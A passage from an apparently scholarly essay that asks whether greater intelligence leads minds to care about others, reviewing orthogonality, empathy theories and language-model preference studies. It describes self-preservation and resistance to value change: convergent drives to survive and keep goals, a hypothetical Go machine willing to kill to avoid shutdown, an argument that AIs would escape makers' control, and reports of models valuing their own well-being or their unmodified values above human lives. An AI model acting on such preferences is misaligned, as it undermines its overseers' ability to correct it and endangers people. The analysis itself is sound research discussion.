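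*Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers a shorter argument. A person who had to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family would work out how to make as many as possible, and would keep going even if the cubes were boring. In another mind, the same calculations could directly control what it does, without a family to feed. That mind might get top marks in an ethics exam and still go on making cubes. The argument makes such a mind easy to imagine, but it assumes that the calculations would work just as well without the human motives behind them.

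The same supplement includes a dialogue between two intelligent birds who feel strongly that a nest should contain a prime number of stones. One doubts that aliens would share this feeling or have a sense of humour, but thinks love and friendship might arise in quite a few evolved species. She is less hopeful about machines, because people make them by a process very unlike evolution.

### Agreeing about means

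Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that minds with very different final values will often adopt the same instrumental goals. He discussed five:

- staying in existence, because a mind that no longer exists can't pursue its goal
- keeping its present final goals, because a future self with other goals would not work for these
- becoming more intelligent
- improving its technology
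- acquiring resources

Even a modest goal might lead a machine to acquire resources without limit. If its goal were to make exactly 32 paperclips, it could make them in a minute, then use ever more resources to check the count.

These goals are not universal. A young sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself for life and digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. Bostrom also noted that minds that face rivals of similar strength, or that lack easy ways to gather resources, may not find expansion worthwhile.

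Agents with completely different values can still want the same means, and this can make conflict between them more likely. Kant quoted King Francis I as promising that he wanted whatever the emperor Charles V wanted, when both wanted Milan. A machine that makes paperclips and one that calculates pi might both seek all the available metal and energy, and humans would be an obstacle to both.

A machine could also treat people well as a means to its goal. But Bostrom warned that a machine calculating pi would destroy people as soon as it expected to get more digits that way than by cooperating with them. Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can likewise break down when one partner is too weak to retaliate. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered two other reasons a machine might treat people well: it might keep a benevolent disposition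 it already had, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They thought none of the three reasons was likely to be enough to make a very intelligent AI benevolent unless its designers had deliberately prepared for it.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines instrumental convergence more precisely. He represents ignorance about an agent's final values by choosing them at random, without favouring any outcome. On his definition, a goal is convergent if an agent with random values would probably pursue it.

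Suppose, for example, that an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to one outcome, and the second lets the agent choose between two others. If each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the favourite is behind the second door with a probability of 2/3, so the agent will probably choose that door. If the second door offered 99 of 100 possible outcomes, the probability would be 99 per cent. Having more options is a kind of power, so most agents would choose power in these cases.

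In real choices, it is often unclear which option brings more power. One might bring money and another influential friends, and the answer may depend on what the agent wants to do with the power. Tarsney proves that no convergent measure of power can rank every pair of options, so observers who know nothing about an agent's values often can't predict its choice. Predictions become more reliable when one option would bring almost total power, because an agent that could get nearly any outcome it liked would do well whatever its values. He assumes that agents maximise expected utility, meaning that they always choose the option with the best average result by their own standards, but humans often don't and artificial minds might not either.

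### Whether a clever mind would change its goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept Bostrom's thesis for intelligence in his narrow sense. But they argue that people who fear superintelligent machines also rely on a broader kind, general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that enjoying the game matters more than winning, and lose on purpose.

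Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In the usual story, this machine realises that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that it could bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it never realises that winning by good play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon see no good reason for its thinking to stop there. They argue that if it can reconsider everything else, it should be able to reconsider its goal.

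The machine could certainly have these thoughts, but they might not affect what it does. The chess-playing adult changes her aim because she already wants the child to be happy. A mind needs some standard to judge a goal, and the Go machine's only standard might be how often it wins. Müller and Cannon consider whether a machine might see what is right without wanting to do it. They reply that defenders of this idea have yet to show that a mind can have such insight without the motivation to act on it.

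In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung (2024) tries to explain how they could. His argument, which concerns a machine with a single final goal, G, is roughly as follows.

1. The machine will replace G only if something motivates it to do so.
2. Since G is its only final goal, nothing motivates it except what helps to achieve G.
3. If it stopped wanting G, it would usually achieve less of G.
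4. So in most situations it has no motive to replace G, however well it understands morality.

In a summary of the paper, Dung compares this to a footballer who wants his team to win. If his loyalties changed, he might join the other side, which would make his present team less likely to win. So his present goal gives him a reason to avoid such a change.

Dung says "in most situations" because there are exceptions, several of which Bostrom had described. A mind might simplify a goal that takes up too much memory, or it might already have a final goal of becoming compassionate. If others can inspect a mind's goals and will deal only with minds that keep their word, a selfish mind that began by caring only about G may also gain by making honesty a final goal. This could lead many minds to value honesty, but only towards partners with something to offer.

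The second step in Dung's argument is essentially Hume's theory. Someone who agrees with Nagel that recognising a reason can create a new desire will reject that step, so the argument cannot persuade a convinced Kantian. It does show that a critic who points to a machine's ability to reconsider its goals must also explain what would make the machine use that ability.

Dung also draws some evidence from machines. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward, such as points in a video game, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned it. Engineers can choose almost any reward, and some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by going round in circles. Dung infers that a system's goals and its skill are independent. But he counts a stable pattern of behaviour as a goal, and the circling systems have not considered an argument against circling. He also leaves open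 whether engineers could teach a full range of real-world abilities with any reward they chose.

A different objection comes from moral realism. The mathematician Olle Häggström pointed out in 2018 that a superintelligence would have to be moral if there were objective moral truths, a clever enough mind could know them, and judging an act to be right always motivated one to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics favoured moral realism (the first condition) and 41 per cent favoured internalism (the third), although realists are probably less likely than others to be internalists.

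Dung replies that a machine that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips has not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which is what a strict internalist would say about Caligula. This reply, even if correct, does not make the machine less dangerous.

Other realists argue that a mind able to discover the truths of mathematics would also discover that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. Aaronson doubts that a machine could master moral philosophy to deceive people without ever using it to question its own goal. But Dung's machine has no motive to question its goal. Even if there are moral truths, reasoning may not lead every mind to them, because reasoning removes contradictions and Gibbard's Caligula is already consistent.

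### Vague and conflicting goals

Dung's argument is strongest when a machine has one precise goal. Humans have many vague goals and often revise them. Dung suggests that our true final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is hard to accept, since some people starve themselves for a political cause. He also suggests that intelligence and final goals might be independent in machines even if they aren't in humans. That is possible, but depends on what kind of goals machines turn out to have.

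Suppose the Go machine learned to want "to win" in a setting where nobody could cheat, so it never had to distinguish playing better than an opponent from being declared the winner. Once it discovers bribery, it must decide which of the two it wants. It cannot decide by protecting its present goal, because either answer would keep that goal. A thought about honour, which Dung's machine would ignore, might then affect its decision.

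Conflicting goals cause more trouble for the argument. An intelligent bee might be loyal to her hive but also have grown fond of her brothers. Each attachment would give her a reason to weaken or get rid of the other. Dung's reasoning predicts that she will be reluctant to lose either, but not what she will do when she can't keep both as they are. Bostrom notes that people with inconsistent goals may want to change some of them to make them more consistent. If the bee does this, her reflection will change what she values.

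So Müller and Cannon are right that reflection can change goals, at least in minds like ours, but it starts from motives the mind already has. The bee that is fond of the drones might decide to protect them or train herself to stop caring about them. A bee that had never felt anything for drones would have no such conflict to resolve.

### When beliefs change values

Some critics think the thesis oversimplifies the mind by assuming that one part represents the world and another contains the goals, so that the first can improve while the second stays the same. Chalmers had already said in 2010 that it was not obvious that humans work this way, or that all AIs would.

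A mind that learns enough may find that its goal refers to something that doesn't exist. For example, a missionary who wants above all to save souls may come to believe that there are no souls. She might then devote herself to people's happiness, or to preserving their memories, or to nothing. AI researchers call this an ontological crisis, where "ontology" means a mind's picture of what exists.

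William Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, argues that humans come through ontological crises because their values are loose. A person wants slightly different things in the morning and in the evening, and picks up some of other people's outlooks by imagining them. When one version of a value stops making sense, the person has others to fall back on. Gillis suggests that any mind capable of pioneering science would need similar flexibility. A machine rigidly attached to paperclips would therefore be too limited to outwit humanity, and a machine able to do so would probably have stopped valuing paperclips first.

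He admits that this offers little reassurance, because the machine might drift towards something equally bad for us. The argument also holds only if the machine has no other way to survive a crisis. It might keep its old concept of a paperclip alongside its new physics, just as physicists still recognise chairs.

Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, rejects both the view that values are independent of intelligence (orthogonal to it) and the view that intelligence determines them (parallel to it). She thinks much of what a mind contains is neither pure belief nor pure value. She argues that simple minds have messier values because a perfectly consistent set of preferences over everything that might happen would take them far too much calculation. In her view, more intelligent minds tend to remove inconsistencies that others could exploit, so minds' values have to change as they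 become more intelligent. Taylor also thinks that a mind's values change when it translates them into a new picture of the world.

If she is right, minds cannot "freely vary" quite as Bostrom wrote. But her argument from consistency is more about the form of a mind's values than their content, so it gives no reason to expect advanced minds to be kind.

The British philosopher Nick Land goes further. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay from 2026, summarises his view that the goals Bostrom treats as means, such as survival and resources, become ends in themselves, and that intelligence comes to seek more intelligence above all. The essay supports this view by arguing that competition favours machines that pursue intelligence directly. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips has to keep its idea of a paperclip intact through every revolution in physics, resist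 changes that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against these rivals. Each of these tasks takes resources, so over time the rivals should win.

Keeping a fixed goal may take very few resources. A machine powerful enough to compete for the solar system would presumably have enough memory to store the definition of a paperclip, and it would have good reason to seek intelligence as a means to its goal. Intelligence also doesn't always win in evolution. One reader replied that ants are very successful, and that swarms of simple, fast-changing agents might defeat a few brilliant ones. The essay's answer is that ants are not competing with us for control of the future.

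The essay itself identifies a more serious problem. Selection works only while there are competitors, and a machine with a foolish goal, such as making paperclips, might defeat all its rivals before that goal put it at a disadvantage. The essay replies that the winner would still need intelligence to keep its position. That gives the machine a reason to stay intelligent, but no reason to change its goal.

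Even if Land and the essay are right, their arguments don't support the hope that intelligence leads to compassion. The essay predicts that minds will converge on the pursuit of intelligence, and acknowledges that such minds might not care whether humans survive.

### Possible, likely and stable

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, another online essay, argues that writers on AI risk defend the modest claim that a clever mind could have bad goals, then rely on a stronger claim about how likely that is. A third claim, that a mind would keep such goals as it reflected and improved, is separate from both.

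There is a strong case that a brilliant planner could want something terrible. Nobody has found a contradiction in the idea, and Armstrong's Oracle suggests how such a planner might work. This is enough to refute the claim that every intelligent mind must be compassionate.

Even if highly intelligent minds without human-like values are possible, how likely they are depends on how minds come to exist. The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations might develop together. If so, a highly intelligent system would normally acquire both abilities, and engineers could not easily remove the moral one without damaging the other. One of his reasons was that psychopaths have cognitive deficits, but the link between psychopathy and general intelligence in humans is very weak. Dung points out that Railton's idea concerns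 moral abilities, which a mind could have without moral motives.

Whether bad goals would be stable is the most uncertain of the three. Dung's argument suggests that precise goals would be stable, while Gillis and Taylor give reasons to expect goals to change in minds that learn a great deal. But if goals are stable, good ones should be stable too. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people caring about babies. Most people would refuse it, even for a large reward, because they care about babies now. A machine that really cared about people would likewise have a reason to keep that concern, even if it could easily delete it.

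Sekatskaya thinks this would work only if the machine regarded the concern as its own. She argues that a machine whose makers threaten to alter or destroy it will treat their values as constraints and try to escape them, and that such machines therefore need legal rights. Her conclusion about rights needs more support, since a machine could have rights and still not care about anyone. But she is right that the reason for good behaviour matters, because a machine that was kind only to stop its makers from altering it would take the pill once they could no longer do so.

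## Theories that tie intelligence to care, 2012 to 2026

Critics of the orthogonality thesis have mostly argued that learning can change what a mind wants, which leaves open whether the change would be for the better. Several theories published since 2012 go further. According to some, a sufficiently intelligent mind would care about others. According to other theories, the way minds learn or evolve gives them empathy, or at least values of some kind.

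### Feeling every pain as one's own

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the British philosopher David Pearce (2012) argues that a "full-spectrum superintelligence" would be benevolent. He accepts that intelligence and kindness look unrelated at first, since some sociopaths do well on IQ tests, know that their victims suffer, and don't care. But he says IQ tests measure only part of intelligence. Full-spectrum superintelligence also includes the ability to take up other minds' perspectives, to tell what matters from what is trivial, and to explore unfamiliar kinds of experience.

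1. Another creature's pain is a real feature of the world, so a mind that represents it badly is missing a fact.
2. Knowing which nerves are firing and what the creature will do next is only part of that fact. The rest is how the pain feels.
3. To represent how a pain feels, a mind must feel something like it.
4. A mind that feels another's pain as its own will not inflict pain needlessly.
5. People care more about their own pain because they are under the illusion that the world centres on them. The illusion helped their ancestors to reproduce, but a mind that understood everything would be free of it.
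6. Such a mind would therefore weigh all suffering impartially.

Pearce does not expect this mind to favour humans. He doubts it would want meat-eating apes like us to carry on as we are, and suggests it might turn us into something happier.

He models feeling another's pain on mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which people who see someone else touched or hurt feel it on their own bodies. He thinks the condition makes deliberate unkindness practically impossible, but there is little evidence for this. In 2007 Michael Banissy and Jamie Ward reported that people with mirror-touch synaesthesia scored higher than others on a questionnaire measure of emotional empathy. In 2016 Simon Baron-Cohen and his colleagues found no such difference.

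Someone who feels another person's pain may not want to help, and may look away instead, as people sometimes do at the scene of an accident. People also put up with their own pain when they want something enough, as marathon runners do, so a machine that felt every pain it caused might still go on making paperclips. If it felt the pain of billions of people at full strength, it would presumably want that to stop, but the easiest way might be to switch off the feeling or to kill everyone quickly. Pearce says only that a full-spectrum mind could not hurt anyone "wantonly", which leaves open the possibility that it would hurt people for a purpose.

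The step to impartiality is also doubtful. In *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, Pearce writes of reaching a "God's-eye-view" in both science and ethics. But a woman can know that the world does not centre on her and still care most about herself, and Sidgwick thought she might be right to. Sharing another's perspective also means sharing its convictions as well as its pains. A mind that fully shared the perspectives of Darwin's bee and the drone would feel both her certainty that the drone must die and the drone's distress. Pearce still needs to explain why that mind should be guided by the distress rather than the certainty, since it would represent both perfectly.

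A reader of *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019), an online excerpt from Pearce's essay, objected that the argument works only if a superintelligence models other minds with the same machinery it uses to model itself. The reply was that a machine without feelings might well take over the world, but would not count as full-spectrum. Pearce also allows that an unconscious machine could fill the universe with bliss or misery without understanding what it was doing. If his definition of the highest intelligence includes feeling others' pain, the best planner in the world could still be indifferent to everyone. He doubts that ordinary digital computers can be conscious and expects full-spectrum minds to be our own genetically enhanced descendants, so his theory gives little reason to expect computers to be kind.

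It could still be right about creatures that feel. Suppose a drug or an implant made people feel strangers' pain much more strongly. If they then became kinder, even to their enemies and even when they could easily look away, that would greatly strengthen the case that feeling others' pain leads to helping them.

### Caring on a larger scale

Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, try to put every mind on one scale, from bacteria to machines. They define stress as the gap between how things are and how they would ideally be for an agent, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the ability to identify stress and work towards relieving it. They compare agents by how far away in space and time their goals can lie, a range they call the agent's cognitive light cone. A bacterium can work towards a better sugar supply close by. A dog probably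 can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months, while people make plans for after their own deaths.

The outcomes an agent cares about can differ from those it can bring about. A chess player may want a checkmate that requires pieces she has already lost. She may also overlook a winning position she could reach because it is too many moves ahead for her to foresee.

Doctor and colleagues use living cells to show how the range of care might grow. Neighbouring cells exchange molecules through channels called gap junctions. When an injury sends calcium from one cell into the next, the calcium carries no marker of which cell was injured, so both cells respond as if the damage were their own. Linked cells can also pursue goals that no single cell could, such as building a limb. In their view, the cells are no less selfish than before, but the self now extends beyond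 the single cell.

This describes cooperation inside a body well, but a larger self can still be ruthless to outsiders. The body kills millions of invading bacteria. A beehive is also something like an enlarged self, and it throws out its own drones.

The team uses the bodhisattva, an ideal in Mahayana Buddhism, to get from a larger self to universal care. A bodhisattva vows to achieve awakening, including knowledge of all things, in order to help every sentient being. Buddhists connect this vow with the insight that there is no lasting self. On this view, a person who sees that her self is a kind of construction has no reason to give it special attention, and comes to care for everyone as naturally as she once cared for herself. In the team's diagrams, the vow makes her range of care infinite but leaves her physical reach unchanged. The team thinks the vow could also push her to become more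 intelligent, because anyone who takes responsibility for all beings will always have more problems to solve.

The team then asks whether an agent could have equally wide goals without being kind. They rate an agent that wants only to know everything below the bodhisattva because it has no drive to change anything. A tyrant who wants to subjugate everyone for his own pleasure also falls short, in their view, because one person's wishes are limited and fairly predictable. Their hardest case is Māra, a demon in Buddhist scripture who wants to prevent every being from awakening. Like the bodhisattva's aim, his covers all beings and has nothing to do with his own comfort. They argue that Māra only wants things to stay as they are, which takes less understanding and less change than helping everyone to flourish.

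This answer underestimates how much Māra's task would demand. Creatures keep finding new ways to escape suffering, so he would have to understand each of them and keep inventing ways to stop them. A more ambitious demon might want every creature to suffer whatever it minded most, which would take as much knowledge and effort as helping them all.

Wide goals also do not have to concern other beings. A machine that wanted to fill the galaxy with paperclips would have a goal with an enormous range in space and time. Doctor and colleagues call the tyrant's wishes narrow and dull. They could say the same of paperclips, but they would then be measuring how interesting a goal is rather than how far it extends.

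Part of the problem is that the team defines "care" broadly enough to include the paperclip machine, which works to close the gap between the actual number of paperclips and its target. In this sense, intelligence and care go together almost by definition. Compassion needs a further step, in which an agent treats others' stress as something to relieve. The team says this only requires turning sensors that normally face inwards to face outwards. But an agent can sense that another is in a bad state without trying to help, as a wolf does when it picks the deer in the worst condition as its prey.

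*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which builds on the theory, proposes a formula for a caring machine. One number in the formula determines how strongly signs of distress affect the machine's predictions and actions, and designers would raise it for the distress of others. This may be a sensible way to build one, but if somebody has to set the number, the machine's care comes from its designers rather than from its intelligence.

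The 2022 theory's main claim is that care drives intelligence. Researchers could test this by training two groups of artificial agents with equally broad and varied goals, but including others' welfare in only one group's goals. If the caring agents became better at solving unrelated problems, the theory would gain support and would then resemble Burkart's idea that our ancestors' motive to help came before their intelligence. Even so, a mind could become intelligent in some other way and never start to care.

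### Values as a filter on the world

The Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces values to the fragility of living things. Unlike a river that is running dry, a thirsty animal looks for water. An organism has to keep producing its own parts, a process called autopoiesis, or it dies. Some things are therefore good for it and others are bad.

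Natural selection removes animals that make bad choices, but an animal does better if something inside it rejects the bad choice first. An animal that tastes a bitter berry, for example, spits it out before the poison can kill it, so its sense of taste stands in for natural selection. Heylighen calls such stand-ins "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. Those that evolved later tend to let an animal look further ahead. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, while imagination lets it avoid the bush. Human selectors include feelings, beliefs and social norms, and the brain does not combine them into a single score.

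Heylighen then argues that a mind without values could not decide what to think about. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns. That gives 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Life outside chess offers many more possibilities. A mind that first built a neutral model of everything and then checked every course of action against its goal would never finish. AI researchers call this the frame problem. In Heylighen's view, values solve it by marking a few things as relevant, so intelligence cannot work without them. He concludes that Bostrom's separation of intelligence from values is unrealistic, and that a machine obsessed with paperclips would be too inflexible to overpower anyone.

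Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen. The strongest chess programs aim only to win, and they still ignore nearly all of those sequences, because they have learned in training which positions tend to lead to a win. A filter can therefore come from experience in pursuing a single goal. Heylighen would reply that chess has fixed rules, whereas a paperclip machine would face hurricanes, rust, termites and endless other obstacles. But the manager of a paperclip factory can't list every obstacle either. She learns which ones usually matter and deals with the rest as they come up.

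Even if a capable mind needs many values, they might not be human-like. A bee's inner selectors attract her to nectar and, in autumn, make her hostile to drones. Kupperman's Throgs could value food, friendship and fair dealing among Throgs, and still enjoy flaying humans. Heylighen says that natural selection promotes selfishness, because an organism basically cares only about its own survival and that of its offspring. So his theory gives us reason to expect evolved minds to want food and avoid injury, but no reason to expect them to pity strangers.

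Heylighen's better argument for optimism is that many values can restrain one another. A plan that is extreme by one standard usually violates another, so a mind with several concerns is less likely to sacrifice everything to one of them. This protects outsiders only if at least one of those concerns is about them. Heylighen thinks AI systems trained on human writing acquire concern for people because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. They would be learning these values from humans, so this explanation would not apply to a mind that had no contact with humans, such as an octopus in the wild.

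Engineers can test Heylighen's frame problem argument by putting machines with one fixed goal and otherwise similar machines with many values in unpredictable surroundings. If the single-goal machines kept failing while the others coped well, that would support his argument. A single-goal machine that coped just as well would be strong evidence against it.

### Empathy as a side effect of learning

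Pearce's argument works only if a mind models others with the same machinery it uses for itself. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2023) gives a reason many minds might do so. A brain receives only a few basic rewards and punishments, such as food and pain, but it represents the world in great detail. It can't try every situation to find out how rewarding each one is, so it has to learn to estimate reward from situations it has experienced and apply those estimates to similar new ones.

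A brain also saves space by reusing concepts. It would need at least twice the storage and experience to represent "I am hurt" and "she is hurt" with nothing in common. If the two share most of their representation, the creature's estimate that its own injury is bad will extend to others' injuries. It then dislikes seeing others hurt, even though its basic rewards are entirely selfish.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a girl's brain estimates how bad a burnt hand will be from two numbers, one that it uses for any burnt hand and one that it adds only when the hand is her own. Both start at zero. After each event, her brain compares its estimate with what the event made her feel and adds half the difference to each number it used.

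| Event | Estimate beforehand | What she feels as a result | New number for any hand | New number for her own hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She burns her hand | 0 | −10 | −5 | −5 |
| She sees her brother burn his | −5 | 0 | −2.5 | −5 |
| She sees it happen again | −2.5 | 0 | −1.25 | −5 |
| She burns her own hand again | −6.25 | −10 | −3.125 | −6.875 |

When the girl first sees her brother's burn, her brain rates it half as bad as her own, although she has never gained anything by caring about him. This is the generalisation Millidge has in mind. But her own hand doesn't hurt, so the estimate was wrong and her brain corrects it. A second burn of her own partly revives her concern. The monkeys and rats that had felt shocks themselves were also more reluctant to shock others. But if she keeps seeing his burns and getting her own, the number for any hand shrinks towards zero and the number for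 her own approaches −10, so she ends up minding only her own burns.

In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that this unlearning would happen almost at once. In his example, a child who likes tofu may expect to like feta because it looks similar, but only until the first bite. A brain must also distinguish "I am eating tofu" from "Ahmed is eating tofu", because only in the first case should it chew and expect to feel full. Once it can tell them apart, it can learn a separate reward for each. Byrnes argues that human empathy must come from something much more durable than a brief confusion, since people have submitted to torture out of concern for others.

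### An inherited circuit for compassion and spite

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes that the durable part is a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which genes build in much the same way in everyone. He describes the details as speculative. In outline, it would work like this:

1. Inborn detectors respond to faces, voices and other signs of a fellow human, and later learning lets the mere thought of a person set off the same signal.
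2. The signal briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings, so any feeling the brain represents at that moment probably belongs to the other person.
3. A part of the brain that has learned to recognise pleasure and distress in oneself now reports them in the other person.
4. If the brain classes that person as a friend, their distress feels bad. If it classes them as an enemy, their distress feels good.

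The same circuit would therefore produce both compassion and spite. It would also prevent the unlearning, because another person's distress would bring a real punishment. Suppose the girl's circuit makes her brother's burn feel like −4. With enough experience, her estimate for any burnt hand will settle at −4, and the extra estimate for her own hand will settle at −6. These estimates are correct, so seeing more burns will not change them.

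Such a circuit would not always lead people to help. As *Social drives 1* (2025) points out, someone who finds a friend's suffering unpleasant can get rid of the feeling by thinking about something else, or by deciding that the friend is fine or is no longer a friend. Greater intelligence might make a person better at both relieving suffering and finding excuses to ignore it.

Millidge and Byrnes disagree less than their titles suggest. In the discussion below his essay, Millidge agreed that people lose much of their empathy with experience. He suggested that where it survives, another part of the brain may check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and supply a real reward or punishment, which is close to Byrnes's circuit. Byrnes accepts that the brain uses many of the same cells to think about one's own happiness and someone else's, and that the circuit may have evolved to use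 this overlap. They still disagree about whether the overlap alone would make a creature care for longer than a moment.

Unlearning might also fail because other people's welfare does affect one's own. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* reports four online experiments that tested whether 1,500 American adults would come to value another person's happiness when it predicted a reward for themselves. According to USC Dornsife, the psychologists' own college, participants came to care more about someone whose happiness had predicted a reward, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. This suggests that concern can begin as self-interest and continue without it. But the participants were adults who could already feel empathy, so the rewards may simply have led them to see the other person as a friend, which Byrnes's theory also allows.

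The evidence from animals favours Byrnes somewhat. Millidge predicts at least some empathy in practically all mammals because they share the same basic way of learning, and findings from rats, elephants and apes fit this prediction. Yet meadow voles, which presumably learn from reward much as prairie voles do, did not comfort companions that had received shocks. Millidge can reply that evolution suppressed their empathy, but that would make his theory harder to test. He also explains psychopathy as a general weakness in learning from reward and punishment, which fits psychopaths who wreck their own plans better than those who succeed.

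Millidge's most interesting suggestion for the question of convergence is that empathy may grow with a mind's capacity, because a better model of the world captures more of what different creatures have in common. But he also notes that a more capable mind may draw finer distinctions. In the example of the burnt hands, a better learner would see sooner both that her brother's pain is like her own and that it doesn't hurt her. His theory also doesn't cover an ideal planner such as AIXI, which wouldn't need to learn an estimate of reward. He expects that AIXI could simulate a person's mind perfectly without feeling anything.

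Artificial agents could provide a clearer test than animals, because researchers can ensure that they have no inherited circuit for empathy. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) examines whether simple artificial networks develop units that respond both when the network acts and when it observes another acting, as some cells in monkeys' brains do. Such units would confirm that networks reuse concepts, which Byrnes already accepts. To decide between the theories, researchers would have to reward agents only for their own welfare, let them live among others until they could easily distinguish themselves from those others, and then test whether they would still give something up to spare another agent harm. If they did, Millidge would be right that learning alone can produce lasting concern. Byrnes's theory would gain most if researchers found a small group of cells in animals whose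 removal ended both compassion and spite but left the animal just as good at predicting what others would do.

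## What language models show about capability and values, 2025 and 2026

Language models are useful for this question because they did not evolve from animals and researchers can measure both their abilities and their apparent values. But they are weak evidence for convergence, because they learn to predict text, much of it written by humans, and companies then train them further to be helpful and avoid harm. A model that sides with the weak may have learned to do so from books, as Heylighen expects, or from trainers who rewarded it. Either way, its kindness supports only the claim that minds can learn values from humans.

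A value that many models share may have a single source, just as helping in ten species of mammal may be inherited from one ancestor. Differences between models can be more informative. If two models were trained on similar text and are about equally capable, but only one cooperates, capability cannot explain the difference.

### What models prefer

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of tasks and had them start work on whichever they chose. The more capable models had stronger preferences and contradicted themselves less often. The models also tended to agree about which questions they would rather answer, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models' rankings. They preferred explaining concepts to making ethical judgements, and avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. They favoured questions from people who sounded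 distressed, which might look like concern. They also had a marked dislike of real estate work. The models agreed less about job tasks such as this, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6.

The link between capability and consistency repeats a finding by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of 500 imagined outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, then gave every outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

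P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the average values differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more reasonable it is to place all its preferences on one scale.

Mazeika's team then compared these scales and found that models with higher scores on a standard knowledge test valued the outcomes more similarly. The team thinks the likely cause of this apparent convergence is that the models learned from overlapping text. The models also had some values that few people would defend. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were less favourable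 to gaining power by force. But they were also more opposed to having their own values changed, which Bostrom would expect of minds with almost any goal.

The exchange rates between lives are the least reliable of these results. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar choices, sometimes as a bare question and sometimes as part of a task, such as writing a news article or a school essay. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, but for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across these settings was 2.47 times the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a modification to an AI above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings. Rewording the question affected the results much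 less than changing the task did.

A model's ranking of outcomes may also have no effect on what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured the preferences of seven models well enough to predict 94 per cent of their other choices. They then asked the models to write essays and other texts for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won. Judges who did not know which outcome was attached to each text preferred the one written for the model's favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Telling the models to try hard improved their work, so they had room to do better.

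In this test, the models ranked outcomes but did not work harder for the ones they ranked higher. However, they wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful, and developers had probably trained them against such causes. The values that affected their work may therefore have come from training.

That training may also explain why the values models profess don't quite match anyone's. According to *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), most leading models come closest to a profile outside the natural range of human values, at the extreme that people most approve of. A model might well profess such values if it learned what people praise rather than how they live.

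### Reasoning and cooperation

Since 2024, developers have released "reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Comparing them with older models gives a rough test of whether more thinking leads to more cooperation. In recent models it seems to make little difference overall. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Three older models without this kind of reasoning cooperated between 43 and 57 per cent of the time, and three newer reasoning models between 52 and 57 per cent. The newer models cooperated in 91 per cent of rounds with generous partners and 18 per cent with exploitative ones. The two generations also differ in size and training, and in the main runs only the newer models had to explain every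 move, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

Experiments in 2025 found that reasoning made models much less cooperative. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared four pairs of models in several games, with 100 trials of each. In their public goods game, four players choose whether to put their money into a fund that doubles it and divides it equally. A player gets back 50 cents of each dollar she contributes, so she does best by keeping her money, although everyone does better if all contribute than if none do. The table shows each pair's results without and then with reasoning.

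| Models | Share given in dictator game | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
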